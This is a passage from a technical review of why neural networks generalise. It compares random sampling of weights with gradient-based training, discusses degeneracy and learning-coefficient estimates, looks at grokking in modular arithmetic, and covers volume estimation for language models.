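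Here, as in Pakman and colleagues' work, the "volume hypothesis" concerns the total volume of good solutions among all weights with zero training error. They point out that other work under the same name concerns the volume around individual minima of the training loss, which is closer to the old idea that flat minima generalise well.

### Guessing until the network fits

Some solutions fit the training data but generalise badly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, produced some in a toy problem by fitting 11 training examples with a "poisoned" loss that also pushed the network to fail on five test examples. Ordinary SGD does not end at such solutions, and they asked whether this is because it follows gradients.

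Chiang and colleagues trained networks with several methods that never compute a gradient, including guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a set fits the training data. These networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent, and Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) cautions that the tasks were very simple.

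Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, made a similar comparison and got the opposite result. Their networks sorted images into two classes using at most 32 training images. The comparison included only networks with zero training error, from either method. They ran SGD without weight decay, elaborate learning-rate schedules or augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), since these could improve generalisation on their own. The random networks still made more errors on new images than the SGD-trained ones. Widening the networks improved the SGD-trained ones but not the random ones.

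Peleg and Hein attribute the earlier agreement to Chiang and colleagues' choices of initial weights and loss normalisation. Normalisation matters because doubling the weights of a network's last layer can change the loss without changing any predicted label. Two networks with equal loss may therefore fit the data to different degrees.

Guess-and-check cannot fit many more than 32 images. A random function labels n two-class images correctly with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in four billion for 32 images. Random networks can succeed even less often on small training sets, because many of them give every image the same label. With ten classes and 300 images, a random function succeeds on average once in 10³⁰⁰ draws.

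In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) accept that random networks that fit the training data can generalise, but think "loss landscape" is a misleading name for the cause. They replicated Chiang and colleagues' result with squared error instead of cross-entropy loss, but could not replicate it with an architecture they had designed to have no preference for simple functions. The result therefore depends on the parameter-function map, as one would expect from the guess-and-check theorems.

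### Treating weights as molecules

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid the guessing by using a method from physics. They treat each weight as the coordinate of an atom and the training loss as the total energy of the atoms. The entropy is then the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test accuracy. A simulation moves all the weights at once under forces derived from the loss, and gradually maps the entropy. The volume of unrestricted weights would be infinite, so they keep every weight between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the width of the network.

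The main image experiment used 500 handwritten digits from MNIST, half for training and half for testing. The network had five convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and only 362 weights. At a training loss of 0.04, the weight settings with the highest entropy classified about 76% of the test images correctly, compared with an average of 68% over 200 SGD runs.

They checked this with a conventional simulation of molecules at low temperature, which does not estimate entropy. Test accuracy slowly rose towards 76% during the simulation. Training loss was also falling, which could have explained the rise, so they looked only at moments when the loss was between 0.040 and 0.041. Test accuracy still rose over time. The weights were drifting from less typical solutions to more typical ones with the same training loss, and the more typical ones generalised better.

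A second image experiment used a ten-layer residual network with 43,604 weights to distinguish deer from frogs, with 2,500 training images from CIFAR-10. High-entropy solutions again clearly outperformed SGD, although Yang and colleagues ran a shorter simulation and tested only one network size because of the computation required.

The advantage shrinks as networks get wider. On MNIST it was largest in the network with two channels per layer, and smaller in networks with three or four. The widest range of widths was tested on a regression problem on points in a spiral, where the advantage faded as the width rose from 30 to 1,000. That test used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight, as the comparison because SGD did much worse. The conclusion that the advantage is larger in narrow networks remains in the journal version, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in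 2026.

The MNIST result is hard to extend to ordinary classifiers because the three networks that classified digits had between 362 and 1,002 weights, while ResNet18 has about 11 million. The gap of eight percentage points also amounts to a difference of only 20 images in a test set of 250.

### Wang-Landau sampling

Pakman and colleagues wanted to sample typical solutions from networks with tens of thousands of weights, using larger training sets than Peleg and Hein's. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1 so that they could count weight settings instead of measuring volume. Their base network has 75,958 weights, which gives 2^75,958 possible settings, or about 10^22,866. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. A typical solution classifies every training image correctly and has the test accuracy Q at which g is largest for that training accuracy.

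There are too many weight settings to list, but the Wang-Landau algorithm can estimate the relative sizes of the groups by sampling. Physicists introduced it in 2001 to count the states of a material at each energy. Suppose a million weight settings have a test accuracy of 75% and a thousand have 85%. A plain random walk would spend about a thousand times as long in the first group. If the walk instead visits each setting with probability proportional to 1/g, where g is the number of settings in its group, it spends equal time in both groups. Since g is unknown at the start, the algorithm adjusts its estimates of g until the walk spends equal time in every group.

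It starts with g = 1 for every pair (A, Q), an empty histogram of visits and a modification factor f = e, and repeats these steps:

1. Flip the signs of a few randomly chosen weights to propose a new setting.
2. Measure the training accuracy A′ and test accuracy Q′ of the proposed network.
3. Accept the proposal with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
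4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by f, and add one visit to the histogram for that pair.
5. When the histogram is nearly flat, clear it and replace f with its square root.

The fourth step makes the walk less likely to return to groups it has already visited often. A larger group gets more visits, so its estimated g rises until the lower chance of returning offsets its size. A large f gives a quick, rough estimate, and the later small values refine it. Pakman and colleagues stopped when log f was at most 2⁻¹⁷, after 17 rounds of square roots. Only the ratios between the estimates are meaningful, but they are enough to find the peak.

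Each proposal flipped between three and nine weights, which led the algorithm to accept about 40% of proposals. Each one required testing the network on all the training images and 10,000 test images. To save time, four or six walks ran in parallel, each in its own band of accuracies, and occasionally exchanged networks where the bands overlapped. The runs with 300 or 600 training images still took between 274 and 645 hours.

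The walks covered only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies within a ten-percentage-point range. Pakman and colleagues placed this range around the peak by trial and error, so they could have missed a second peak outside it.

### From 30 to 600 training images

The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. On MNIST with 30 training images, the typical random solution of the base network classified 28.5% of test images correctly, compared with 58.7% for full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training images at every step. With 300 images the figures were 66.6% and 83.2%, and with 600 they were 75.0% and 88.5%. The advantage of gradient descent fell from 30.2 percentage points to 16.6 and then to 13.5.

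The table gives the advantage of the trained solution over the typical random solution, in percentage points. The second network has an extra convolutional layer, and the third has twice as many units in its hidden layer.

| Images and network | Full-batch, 30 | 300 | 600 | SGD, 30 | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
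| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

The gap is smaller at 600 images than at 30 in all 12 series, but in four of them it grows between 300 and 600. These increases may be noise. For the deeper network on MNIST, Pakman and colleagues report an uncertainty of 4 to 6 points in the accuracy of full-batch training at those two sizes, which is about as large as the increase. The gap remains at least 5 points in every series.

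How fast the advantage shrinks also depends on the measure used. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on MNIST, so the two methods can be compared by their gains above 10%. With the base network, the typical random solution's gain is 38% of full-batch training's gain with 30 training images, 77% with 300 and 83% with 600. By this measure, the network's architecture accounts for most of the gain once data are plentiful.

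Any gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, so the shrinking gaps in the table do not by themselves show that the optimiser is becoming unimportant. With 30 images, the random solution makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained network, and this ratio rises to 2.0 with 300 images and 2.2 with 600. For all three networks, the ratio is higher at 600 images than at 30 on MNIST, but lower on Fashion-MNIST.

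Full-batch training was more accurate than SGD in 16 of the 18 cases. Gradient training's advantage here therefore does not come from the random choice of batches, which many explanations of implicit bias rely on.

As the training set grew, the count g also fell away more steeply on both sides of its peak, so a random solution became less likely to be much better or worse than the typical one.

Pakman and colleagues explain the conflict between the earlier results by the size of the training set. Peleg and Hein found an advantage for SGD with few images, and Yang and colleagues found the reverse with more. Training-set size can't be the whole explanation, because the MNIST experiment of Yang and colleagues had only 250 training images. At 300 images, the typical binary network was still 6.5 to 16.6 points behind gradient training on the same kind of digits. The experiments differ in other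 ways that might matter. Yang and colleagues had 0.7 training images per weight, compared with 0.004 for the base binary network at 300 images. They also compared networks with the same training loss instead of the same number of training errors.

The experiment is also restricted to binary weights. Pakman and colleagues trained the network with BinaryConnect, which stores a real number for each weight, updates that number by gradient descent and uses its sign in the network. This method may be biased towards different solutions than ordinary training. Binary weights have only finitely many settings, so the volume of low-loss settings cannot shrink smoothly as the loss tolerance decreases. The experiment therefore cannot relate generalisation to the learning coefficient λ.

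### Width, depth and data

The evidence on width is contradictory. Pakman and colleagues found that doubling the hidden layer's width raised the accuracy of typical solutions in five of six cases, while Peleg and Hein found no benefit. An earlier study of the spiral problem with 40 training points, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022), found that extra width made typical solutions worse and extra depth made them better. Across eight comparisons in that study, networks trained with Adam reached test accuracies of 71% to 78%, while typical solutions with the same training loss reached 83% to 87%.

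In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) study matrix factorisation, a simple kind of network in which a product of weight matrices has to match a matrix that the data only partly reveal. They prove that guess-and-check generalises worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. To their knowledge, the width result is the first standard case in which guess-and-check is provably inferior to gradient descent. Their analysis covers both linear and nonlinear activations.

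A 2 × 2 matrix illustrates why adding hidden units can make guess-and-check less accurate. With one hidden unit, the network computes a matrix of rank 1, so three known entries determine the fourth, which is the product of the two entries next to it divided by the entry opposite. If the target also has rank 1, any guess that fits the three known entries must get the fourth right. With h hidden units, each entry is a sum of h random products. If the weights are scaled to keep the sums at a fixed size, the four entries become nearly independent Gaussian numbers as h grows. Fitting three entries then gives almost no information about the fourth, so guess-and-check fills it in almost at random.

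Depth has the reverse effect because products of many random matrices are close to rank 1. For 2 × 2 matrices with independent Gaussian entries, each extra factor typically halves the ratio of the product's smaller singular value to its larger one, so after ten factors the ratio is about a thousandth. The effective parameter counts of linear networks with low-rank targets follow the same pattern.

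This theory covers low-rank targets, and nobody knows how closely image labels resemble them. But it shows that the volume hypothesis can hold for one architecture and fail for another that computes the same functions.

The amount of data also affects which solutions have a large volume, and with little data the largest-volume solutions can generalise poorly. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured the volume around minima that networks reached with different amounts of training data. In the loss landscape of a small dataset, the minima found by training on that dataset had the largest volume. Networks trained on so little data generalise poorly, so Fan and colleagues regard these minima as counterexamples to the idea that flat minima generalise well. Although they measured basins around individual solutions rather than the total volume of good solutions, their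 result agrees with the low accuracy of typical binary networks with 30 images.

### Training settings and degeneracy in ResNet18

If optimisers differ from random sampling, they may also differ in how degenerate their solutions are. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and estimated λ by sampling during training. One at a time, they varied SGD's learning rate (which sets the size of each step), batch size (the number of images in each step) and momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next).

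Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with a lower estimated λ and higher test accuracy. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not distinguish the solutions. The patterns for learning rate and batch size were very similar whether or not SGD used momentum. Stronger L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, was also associated with a lower estimated λ.

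Each comparison changed only one setting, so these experiments are good evidence that the settings affect both the estimate and the accuracy. They do not show that greater degeneracy causes the higher accuracy, because a larger learning rate could improve accuracy and lower λ through separate mechanisms. Testing whether degeneracy itself improves accuracy would require changing a solution's degeneracy while keeping everything else that affects accuracy the same, which Lau and colleagues did not attempt.

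The λ estimates can't be checked against exact values, and they may reflect something besides degeneracy. Standard ResNet18 uses batch normalisation, which makes its outputs insensitive to the overall size of the weights in many layers. Doubling those weights leaves the function unchanged but reduces the curvature in their directions to a quarter, so a sampler with fixed settings can give a lower estimate even though the true λ is the same. Learning rates affect the size of weights, so this could produce part of the pattern. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because L2 regularisation shrinks weights and should therefore raise the estimate, yet the estimate fell.

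### Natural gradient descent

Changing the optimiser itself is a stronger intervention. Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, compared SGD with natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F:

change in w = −η (F + κI)⁻¹ × gradient.

Here η is the learning rate, I is the identity matrix and κ is a smoothing constant that keeps the inverse finite where F has zero eigenvalues. Near a minimum where F equals the Hessian, in a direction with curvature h and remaining distance δ, SGD moves by ηhδ and natural gradient descent moves by ηδ × h/(h + κ). The fraction h/(h + κ) has the same form as a term in MacKay's count. With curvatures of 1 and 0.0001, SGD is 10,000 times slower in the flatter direction. With the same curvatures and κ = 0.00001, natural gradient descent covers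 91% as much of the remaining distance in the flatter direction as in the steeper one.

Saghir and colleagues expected these larger moves in flat directions to carry the weights away from highly degenerate regions. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks of various sizes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Natural gradient descent consistently gave a higher estimated λ and a higher Hessian trace (the sum of the curvatures in all directions).

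Two further experiments make a causal link to the optimiser more plausible. One varied the smoothing κ, which at very large values turns natural gradient descent into SGD with a different learning rate. The estimated λ fell accordingly as κ increased.

Saghir and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units by SGD until the estimate of λ settled, then continued training one copy with SGD and another with natural gradient descent. The estimate often rose under natural gradient descent and stayed level or rose more slowly under SGD. With higher learning rates for natural gradient descent, the estimate rose faster and levelled off at a higher value.

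Saghir and colleagues conclude that natural gradient descent moves the weights away from degenerate minima by changing the direction of the updates. Larger steps alone do not seem to explain the effect. When they raised the learning rate of SGD a hundredfold after the same kind of start, the loss dropped sharply but the estimated λ did not rise.

These experiments show that the optimiser affects the estimate of λ in small networks. As with ResNet18, the estimate could reflect curvature at a finite tolerance, and many measurements came from mid-training points that were not minima. The experiments also do not establish that the rise in λ makes predictions worse, because the theorem linking the two applies to Bayesian learners.

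### How noise could favour degenerate solutions

Larsson suggests a mechanism for the drift towards degenerate solutions, at least when the noise in training is equally strong in all directions. In his example, with the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the weights leave the axis w₁ = 0 for the more degenerate axis w₂ = 0 because the region of low loss around the second axis is wider.

On the axis w₁ = 0, the width of the low-loss region at height w₂ is proportional to 1/w₂². Noise constantly pushes the weights off the axis, and a wider region leaves them more room, so the weights drift along the axis at an average rate equal to the slope of the logarithm of the width, which is −2/w₂. This drift grows without limit as w₂ approaches zero and traps the weights on the other axis, w₂ = 0. On that axis the width is proportional to 1/√|w₁| and the drift is −1/(2w₁), which is too weak to hold the weights at the origin,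 so they keep moving randomly along it.

The drift can be slow. Suppose the noise in each step has a standard deviation of √2 times the learning rate η. In the limit of small steps, weights that start at w₂ = 1 on the axis w₁ = 0 take on average 1/(2η²) steps to reach the more degenerate axis, which is 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 500,000 at 0.001. In a training run of fixed length, a higher learning rate would therefore leave more solutions in degenerate regions, which matches the direction of the ResNet18 results.

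For a general analytic loss, Larsson's candidate for the limiting motion depends on grouping the solutions into strata by their local learning coefficient and multiplicity. Inside the region he analyses, this motion can leave a stratum only by entering a more degenerate one. The weights should then move through increasingly degenerate strata until they reach the most degenerate one connected to their starting point along the solution set. They would not reach a more degenerate solution separated from them by higher loss.

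The match with ResNet18 is only an analogy, because ReLU networks and ordinary SGD fall outside Larsson's assumptions. With squared error, a network that fits every training example exactly has a zero gradient on every batch, so ordinary SGD has no noise to move it along the solution set and stops. Adding noise to the weights or labels would keep it moving.

Larsson also points out that he analyses the loss on a fixed training set, while Watanabe's theory relates generalisation to degeneracy in the loss over the full data distribution. Some weights that fit a training set perfectly may give wrong answers on all other data, and these too can be highly degenerate solutions of the training problem. A drift towards degeneracy helps generalisation only if the degenerate solutions for the training set are largely the same as those for the full distribution.

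### Symmetry in wide networks

Redundancy could also help gradient descent by making good solutions easier to reach. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) studies wider networks in which several copies replace one hidden unit. Each copy keeps the original incoming weights, and the copies' outgoing weights add up to the original unit's outgoing weight.

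Suppose the loss has a curvature of 16 in a unit's incoming weight and 1 in its outgoing weight, with no interaction between the two. If m identical copies replace the unit and split its output equally, the curvature becomes 16/m in the direction that moves all the incoming weights together, and m in the direction that moves all the outgoing weights together. With four copies, both curvatures are 4. Their product is still 16, but their sum has fallen from 17 to 8. The loss is flat to second order in the other directions.

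Gradient descent is faster when curvatures are similar, because a step size that suits the steepest direction also works in the others. Sareen and colleagues prove that equal splitting always preserves the product of the non-zero curvatures and can reduce their sum. When they trained convolutional classifiers on CIFAR-10, either on the labels or to imitate a narrower network, wider networks ended at minima with more even curvatures. The theorem shows only that well-conditioned minima exist in wide networks, not that training reaches them.

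They also bound how often random initial weights land near a solution. For one input, one output and a target that a narrower network can compute, adding a hidden unit to a network with n units changes the probability of starting within ε of the minimum loss by a factor of at least

0.156 × A(n + 1)² × ((n + 1)/n)ⁿ × (ε/C)^(1/4),

where A is the sum of the absolute sizes of the target's outgoing weights and C limits how fast the loss rises along the direction that splitting makes flat. If A and C are both 1, this factor exceeds 1 from 16 units onwards for ε = 10⁻⁸, and from 49 units for ε = 10⁻¹².

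At any fixed width, however, the guaranteed factor goes to zero as ε goes to zero. A wider network may therefore have more low-loss volume at the tolerances that matter early in training, but less at very fine ones. This fits the exact results for tanh networks with one input and a target of zero, where each extra unit raises λ slightly.

Sareen and colleagues suggest that the same symmetries favour generalisation. If the labels come from a simple function plus random noise, fitting the noise takes extra units, so the simple function has the larger family of equivalent solutions. They do not test this, or account for the simple function fitting the noisy labels less well than a solution that memorises them. For a Bayesian learner, the free energy formula determines whether the extra volume makes up for the worse fit, but there is no such formula for gradient descent.

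## Modular arithmetic: memorising and generalising solutions compared

Addition modulo p wraps around like a clock, starting again from zero when the sum reaches p, so 40 + 20 is 7 modulo 53. All the sums form a table with p rows and p columns. Researchers train a network on a random part of the table and test it on the rest. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no information about their order.

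A network can fit the training entries by memorising them, which leaves its other answers to chance, or by learning a rule that works for the whole table. One such rule represents each number as an angle, so that addition modulo p becomes rotation around a circle. Both kinds of solution can reach almost zero training loss, so comparing their degeneracy avoids the difference in fit that complicated the comparison in the toy model of superposition.

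Training often produces the lookup table before the generalising solution. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that a small transformer reached nearly perfect training accuracy while its test accuracy stayed low. After much more training, test accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking.

A rough count suggests that, with enough data, the rule should fill more volume than the lookup tables. If p is 53 and lookup tables answer unseen entries at random, only one in 53 of the tables that fit the existing training examples will also fit a new one, while the rule fits every example.

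### λ for a lookup table and for a rule

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives learning coefficients for a network with one hidden layer of K units that square their input. For the numbers a and b, a unit computes (u_a + t_b)², where u_a and t_b are its weights for those numbers. The square contains the product 2u_a t_b, which lets the unit combine the two numbers. Each unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing weights, one for each possible answer.

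For the rule, the effective parameter count is the number of directions in weight space that change the function. Each unit contributes 3p − 1 of these directions instead of 3p, because polynomial networks have a rescaling symmetry. If there is no other redundancy, the total for K units is K(3p − 1).

For the lookup table, they assume that early training changes only the outgoing weights and leaves the hidden units in their random initial state. The count is then p times the number of linearly independent hidden units. They place it between p(2p − 1) and pK. It equals pK when K is below p², because randomly weighted squaring units are then linearly independent on the full table.

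| Solution | Effective parameter count, 2λ | With p = 53 and K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, incoming weights frozen | pK | 54,272 |
| Rule that uses every unit | K(3p − 1) | 161,792 |
| Rule that uses a quarter of the units | (K/4)(3p − 1) | 40,448 |

Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a higher λ to a lower one, but their formulas give this order only if the rule uses less than about a third of the units. They allow for this possibility, and call K(3p − 1) a reference value that real solutions may fall below. Here K(3p − 1) is 161,792, which cannot be the exact number of outputs that small weight changes can alter independently, because the complete output table contains only 53³ = 148,877 numbers. The formula assumes that the inputs can distinguish any two quadratic functions, but the inputs here are pairs of symbols, which cannot.

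The experiments do not settle the order either. After training, the estimated λ grew linearly with both p and K, as the formula for the rule predicts, but so does pK, the count for the lookup table. The absolute values cannot settle it because changing the sampler's settings changed the estimate for the same trained network by orders of magnitude. At the settings used for the main results, the quadratic approximation from the section on linear networks counts a direction as half a parameter only if its curvature is about 0.17.

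If a wide network contained the same small solution as a narrow one, plus idle units, λ should stay about the same as width increases. Instead it grows, and Cullen and colleagues conclude that wider networks learn different solutions. This counts against applying the narrow-teacher argument directly to what training finds, although a narrow solution may still exist inside the wide network.

### When λ falls

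Cullen and colleagues also tracked λ during training, averaging over 100 runs with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units. The estimated λ peaked before test accuracy rose, fell as test accuracy rose, and kept falling after both training and test accuracy had levelled off. Averaging can hide the order of events in individual runs if the runs generalise at different times.

The estimate of λ uses only training data, so it does not just repeat the test result. However, the Hessian trace, the sum of all the curvatures, rose and fell in nearly the same way until the end of grokking, so λ gave little information beyond the trace during the transition. The two diverged only afterwards, when the trace began to rise while the estimated λ kept falling. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while sharpening the directions that remained in use.

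These estimates are for the loss on the training entries, so they do not measure the λ in Watanabe's λ/n formula. A lookup table of the training entries is not a minimum of the loss over the full table.

### Predicting the delay from free energy

If a difference in free energy drives grokking, it might also determine how long grokking takes. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tested whether the logarithm of the delay depends linearly on the change in free energy, using 500 networks trained on 40% of the table for addition modulo 53.

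Only 168 networks grokked. A straight line fitted to their results had a negative slope but explained little of the variation. The paper describes this as consistent with the hypothesis, but its signs conflict. It defines the change as free energy before grokking minus free energy after, which is positive when free energy falls, and then treats it as negative. Whether the slope supports or contradicts the hypothesis depends on which sign convention is used. Restricting the analysis to networks that grokked also excludes any whose delay would have been longer than the training run.

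The same test on the superposition model gave a positive slope, which became negative with a simpler method of detecting transitions. The paper calls that experiment inconclusive. In a footnote, it reports a regression task in which a wide memorising network had a lower estimated λ than a model that generalised. Because the two models had different architectures, this does not directly contradict the claim about grokking, but it shows that a low λ alone does not identify the solution that generalises.

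Results for polynomials also cast doubt on the estimator. A polynomial of degree d is a regular model with d + 1 coefficients, so λ should be (d + 1)/2, but the estimates were lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrower interval around zero. The paper's suggested explanation, that different polynomials can be identical on an interval, is mathematically impossible. A more likely reason is that high powers of numbers between −1 and 1 are tiny, so their coefficients barely affect the loss and the sampler misses them. The training set also has only 500 data points, too few to determine all the coefficients of the largest polynomials.

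### Measuring volume directly

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, measured volume instead of λ. They used the kind of molecular simulation that Yang and colleagues had used on images. They trained a one-layer transformer on half of a 67 × 67 table and tested it on the other half.

As in that work, the simulation estimated the relative volume of weight settings at each combination of training loss and test accuracy, within limits on the size of the weights. The simulation for addition took 60 million steps and about 6,000 GPU-hours.

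Among networks with low training loss, those with high test accuracy occupied the largest volume for both x + y and the harder function x² + y. Networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, first reached states with a much smaller volume and low test accuracy, and moved to the larger set only when they grokked. Networks trained on a third function, x³ + xy² + y, never learned it, and the largest-volume networks did not generalise either. Generalising solutions therefore do not always occupy the largest volume, even when the function can be written in one line.

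Zhang and colleagues compare grokking to the slow relaxation of glass. A liquid that cools too quickly solidifies before its molecules can settle into their most stable arrangement, and then changes very slowly. In the analogy, training loss is energy, rapid fitting is rapid cooling, and the lookup table is the glass. The volumes are measured at a finite loss within fixed limits, so they support the volume hypothesis for two of the functions but don't show which kind of solution has the lower λ.

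### Why training reaches the larger set later

A solution's volume determines how likely a random draw is to land on it, but training starts at one point and follows the slope of the loss. One explanation for the delay in generalising is that memorising is faster because there is a lookup table near almost any starting point. Cullen and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 random hidden units on about 1,120 examples, so changing the outgoing weights alone could nearly fit all the data. Learning the rule requires coordinated changes to the incoming weights, and Cullen and colleagues cite earlier theory in which the gradient for these weights is mostly noise at first. Zhang and colleagues add that gradients become very small once the training loss is low, which slows any later move to the rule.

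A second explanation is that the weights must shrink before the network can generalise. Liu and colleagues proposed that good solutions lie in a limited range of weight norms (the norm is the length of the weight vector). Zhang and colleagues found that fixing the norm at 30 nearly eliminated grokking on addition. With the norm fixed, the training path stayed close to the largest-volume states, and the simulation showed no severe memorisation. This is good evidence that weight norm affects the delay before generalisation, at least in this network.

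*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, by Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, explains how weight decay can cause delayed generalisation. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, gradient flow with weak weight decay first approaches the solution it would have reached without the decay. The flow then drifts among solutions towards a smaller norm, over a time inversely proportional to the strength of the decay.

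A network with two weights shows the difference in speed. Suppose the product ab should equal 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², and weight decay adds ½μ(a² + b²). Under gradient flow, a² − b² shrinks in proportion to e^(−2μt), whatever the fitting error. If training starts at a = 4 and b = 0 with μ = 0.001, the error falls below about 1% in 0.3 units of time, but a² − b² takes 347 units to halve. The weights fit the data almost at once, then drift slowly towards a = b = 1 with almost no change in the function. But in modular arithmetic, networks with the same training loss can give different test answers, so a similar drift could lead from a lookup table to the rule.

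A network can generalise without a small weight norm. Zhang and colleagues built an optimiser called WanD that steers away from levels of training loss it has visited often and adds random noise to the weights. On addition, it generalised with a weight norm of about 175, and test accuracy rose almost as soon as training accuracy did. It took about 2,000 steps to generalise, roughly as many as AdamW, so the delay shrank mainly because it fitted the training data later. They describe WanD as sensitive to its settings and unstable near generalisation. A modified version generalised nearly three times as fast as AdamW on x² + y, but it used test accuracy to decide how to combine the two optimisers, so this is not a fair comparison of training methods.

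A third explanation is that a barrier separates the two kinds of solution. Rubin and colleagues found two separate free energy minima in two-layer networks and concluded that grokking crosses a barrier between them. Zhang and colleagues found no dip in volume between low and high test accuracy at low training loss in their transformer, and say that this disproves the barrier account. That conclusion is too broad, because they studied different networks and tasks than Rubin and colleagues did. Their map also has only two coordinates, training loss and test accuracy, and the simulation adds together all networks with the same values of both, which could hide a bottleneck in weight space.

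Even without a barrier, the weights might take a long time to find the larger region. *How to explain grokking* (2024) describes grokking as a random walk among zero-loss solutions, from narrow ravines to wide valleys. Each extra training example shrinks the region where the walk starts, so the delay should fall exponentially as the training set grows, as Power and colleagues had observed. But the AdamW networks of Zhang and colleagues grokked while using all the training data at every step, so grokking does not require random batches.

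Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, measured how the weights move during the delay. They trained transformers on x² + y modulo 67, again with all the training data at every step. The distance the weights moved in 20 steps fell about a hundredfold in the first 100 steps and another hundredfold by step 10,000. Once the network had memorised the training data, the weights followed a nearly straight path, unlike a random walk. Copies of a network that separated after 100 or 1,000 steps stayed much more alike than copies that separated at the start, even though each copy was given different small random disturbances.

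Chan and colleagues interpret these results as signs of a glass. Drift from weight decay could also produce slow, nearly straight motion, so the measurements are consistent with both explanations.

Whenever the path became nearly straight during training, they swapped the values of randomly chosen pairs of weights within the same layer. Swapping about 1% of the weights substantially shortened the delay, and large random noise had a similar effect. A swap does not change the weight norm, so the immediate benefit cannot come from shrinking the weights. The result supports the idea that slow movement prolongs memorisation, but it does not show that the weights are drawn to the larger volume. Swaps could also help by damaging the lookup table, which would raise the training loss and restore the gradients needed to learn the rule.

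## Language models: local volume, compression and estimated complexity

Unlike a network that adds numbers modulo 67, a language model has no complete table of correct answers to learn, and nobody knows the lowest loss it could reach. Its exact λ is also unknown, because the exact formulas cover only linear networks and a few small nonlinear ones. Researchers can't list or sample all the solutions of a network this size, so they can only start from one trained model, change its weights and measure the effect.

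Training also usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, which causes trouble for the estimator from the section on linear networks. It multiplies the average rise in loss near the trained weights by nβ. If the loss still slopes downhill there, the sampler drifts down the slope and finds lower losses than the one it started from. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the extreme case, a loss with a constant gradient g and no curvature. The estimate is then

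−(nβ)² × ‖g‖² / κ,

where κ is the strength of the pull towards the trained weights. With nβ = 30 and κ = 300, a gradient of length 1 gives −3 and a gradient of length 10 gives −300, although λ cannot be negative. An older formula by Imai uses the variance of the sampled losses instead of their average, so it needs no reference loss. On the same slope it gives +3 and +300. The variance also picks up noise from evaluating the loss on small batches. In a small digit classifier, Cai found that this noise made up 77.5% of the variance at one checkpoint.

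### Walking to the edge of the region

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose measure changes in the network's outputs, so the network doesn't need to be at a minimum. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average difference between the log-probabilities of the trained network and the altered one, weighted by the trained network's probabilities. Like the behavioural loss of Bushnaq and colleagues, it is zero at the trained weights wherever training stopped. The usual tolerance is 0.01 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

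The local volume is the size of the region around the trained weights where the divergence stays below this tolerance. It includes only the weights that a straight line from the trained network can reach without leaving the region. To estimate it, Scherlis and Belrose pick a random direction u and search for the distance r(u) at which the divergence hits the limit. They repeat this for many directions and combine the distances:

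volume = volume of a ball of radius 1 × average of r(u)^d,

where d is the number of weights. In two dimensions this is the area formula πr², with r² averaged over all directions. Some directions have no edge, for example those that change only the weights of a pixel that is always blank. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight the region by the Gaussian distribution that supplied the network's initial weights. The result is the probability that a fresh random draw would land in the region.

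### Why simple sampling misses most of the volume

The power d makes the average sensitive to long directions. In a model with 31 million weights, a direction 1% longer than another contributes about 10^134,000 times as much.

For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with 500 half-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 100 has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean of the lengths. But a random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance r from the centre to the surface. 1/r² is close to the average of 1/R² over the half-axes R, which is about 0.5, so r is about 1.41. The volume of a ball of that radius is too small by a factor of roughly 10⁸⁵⁰.

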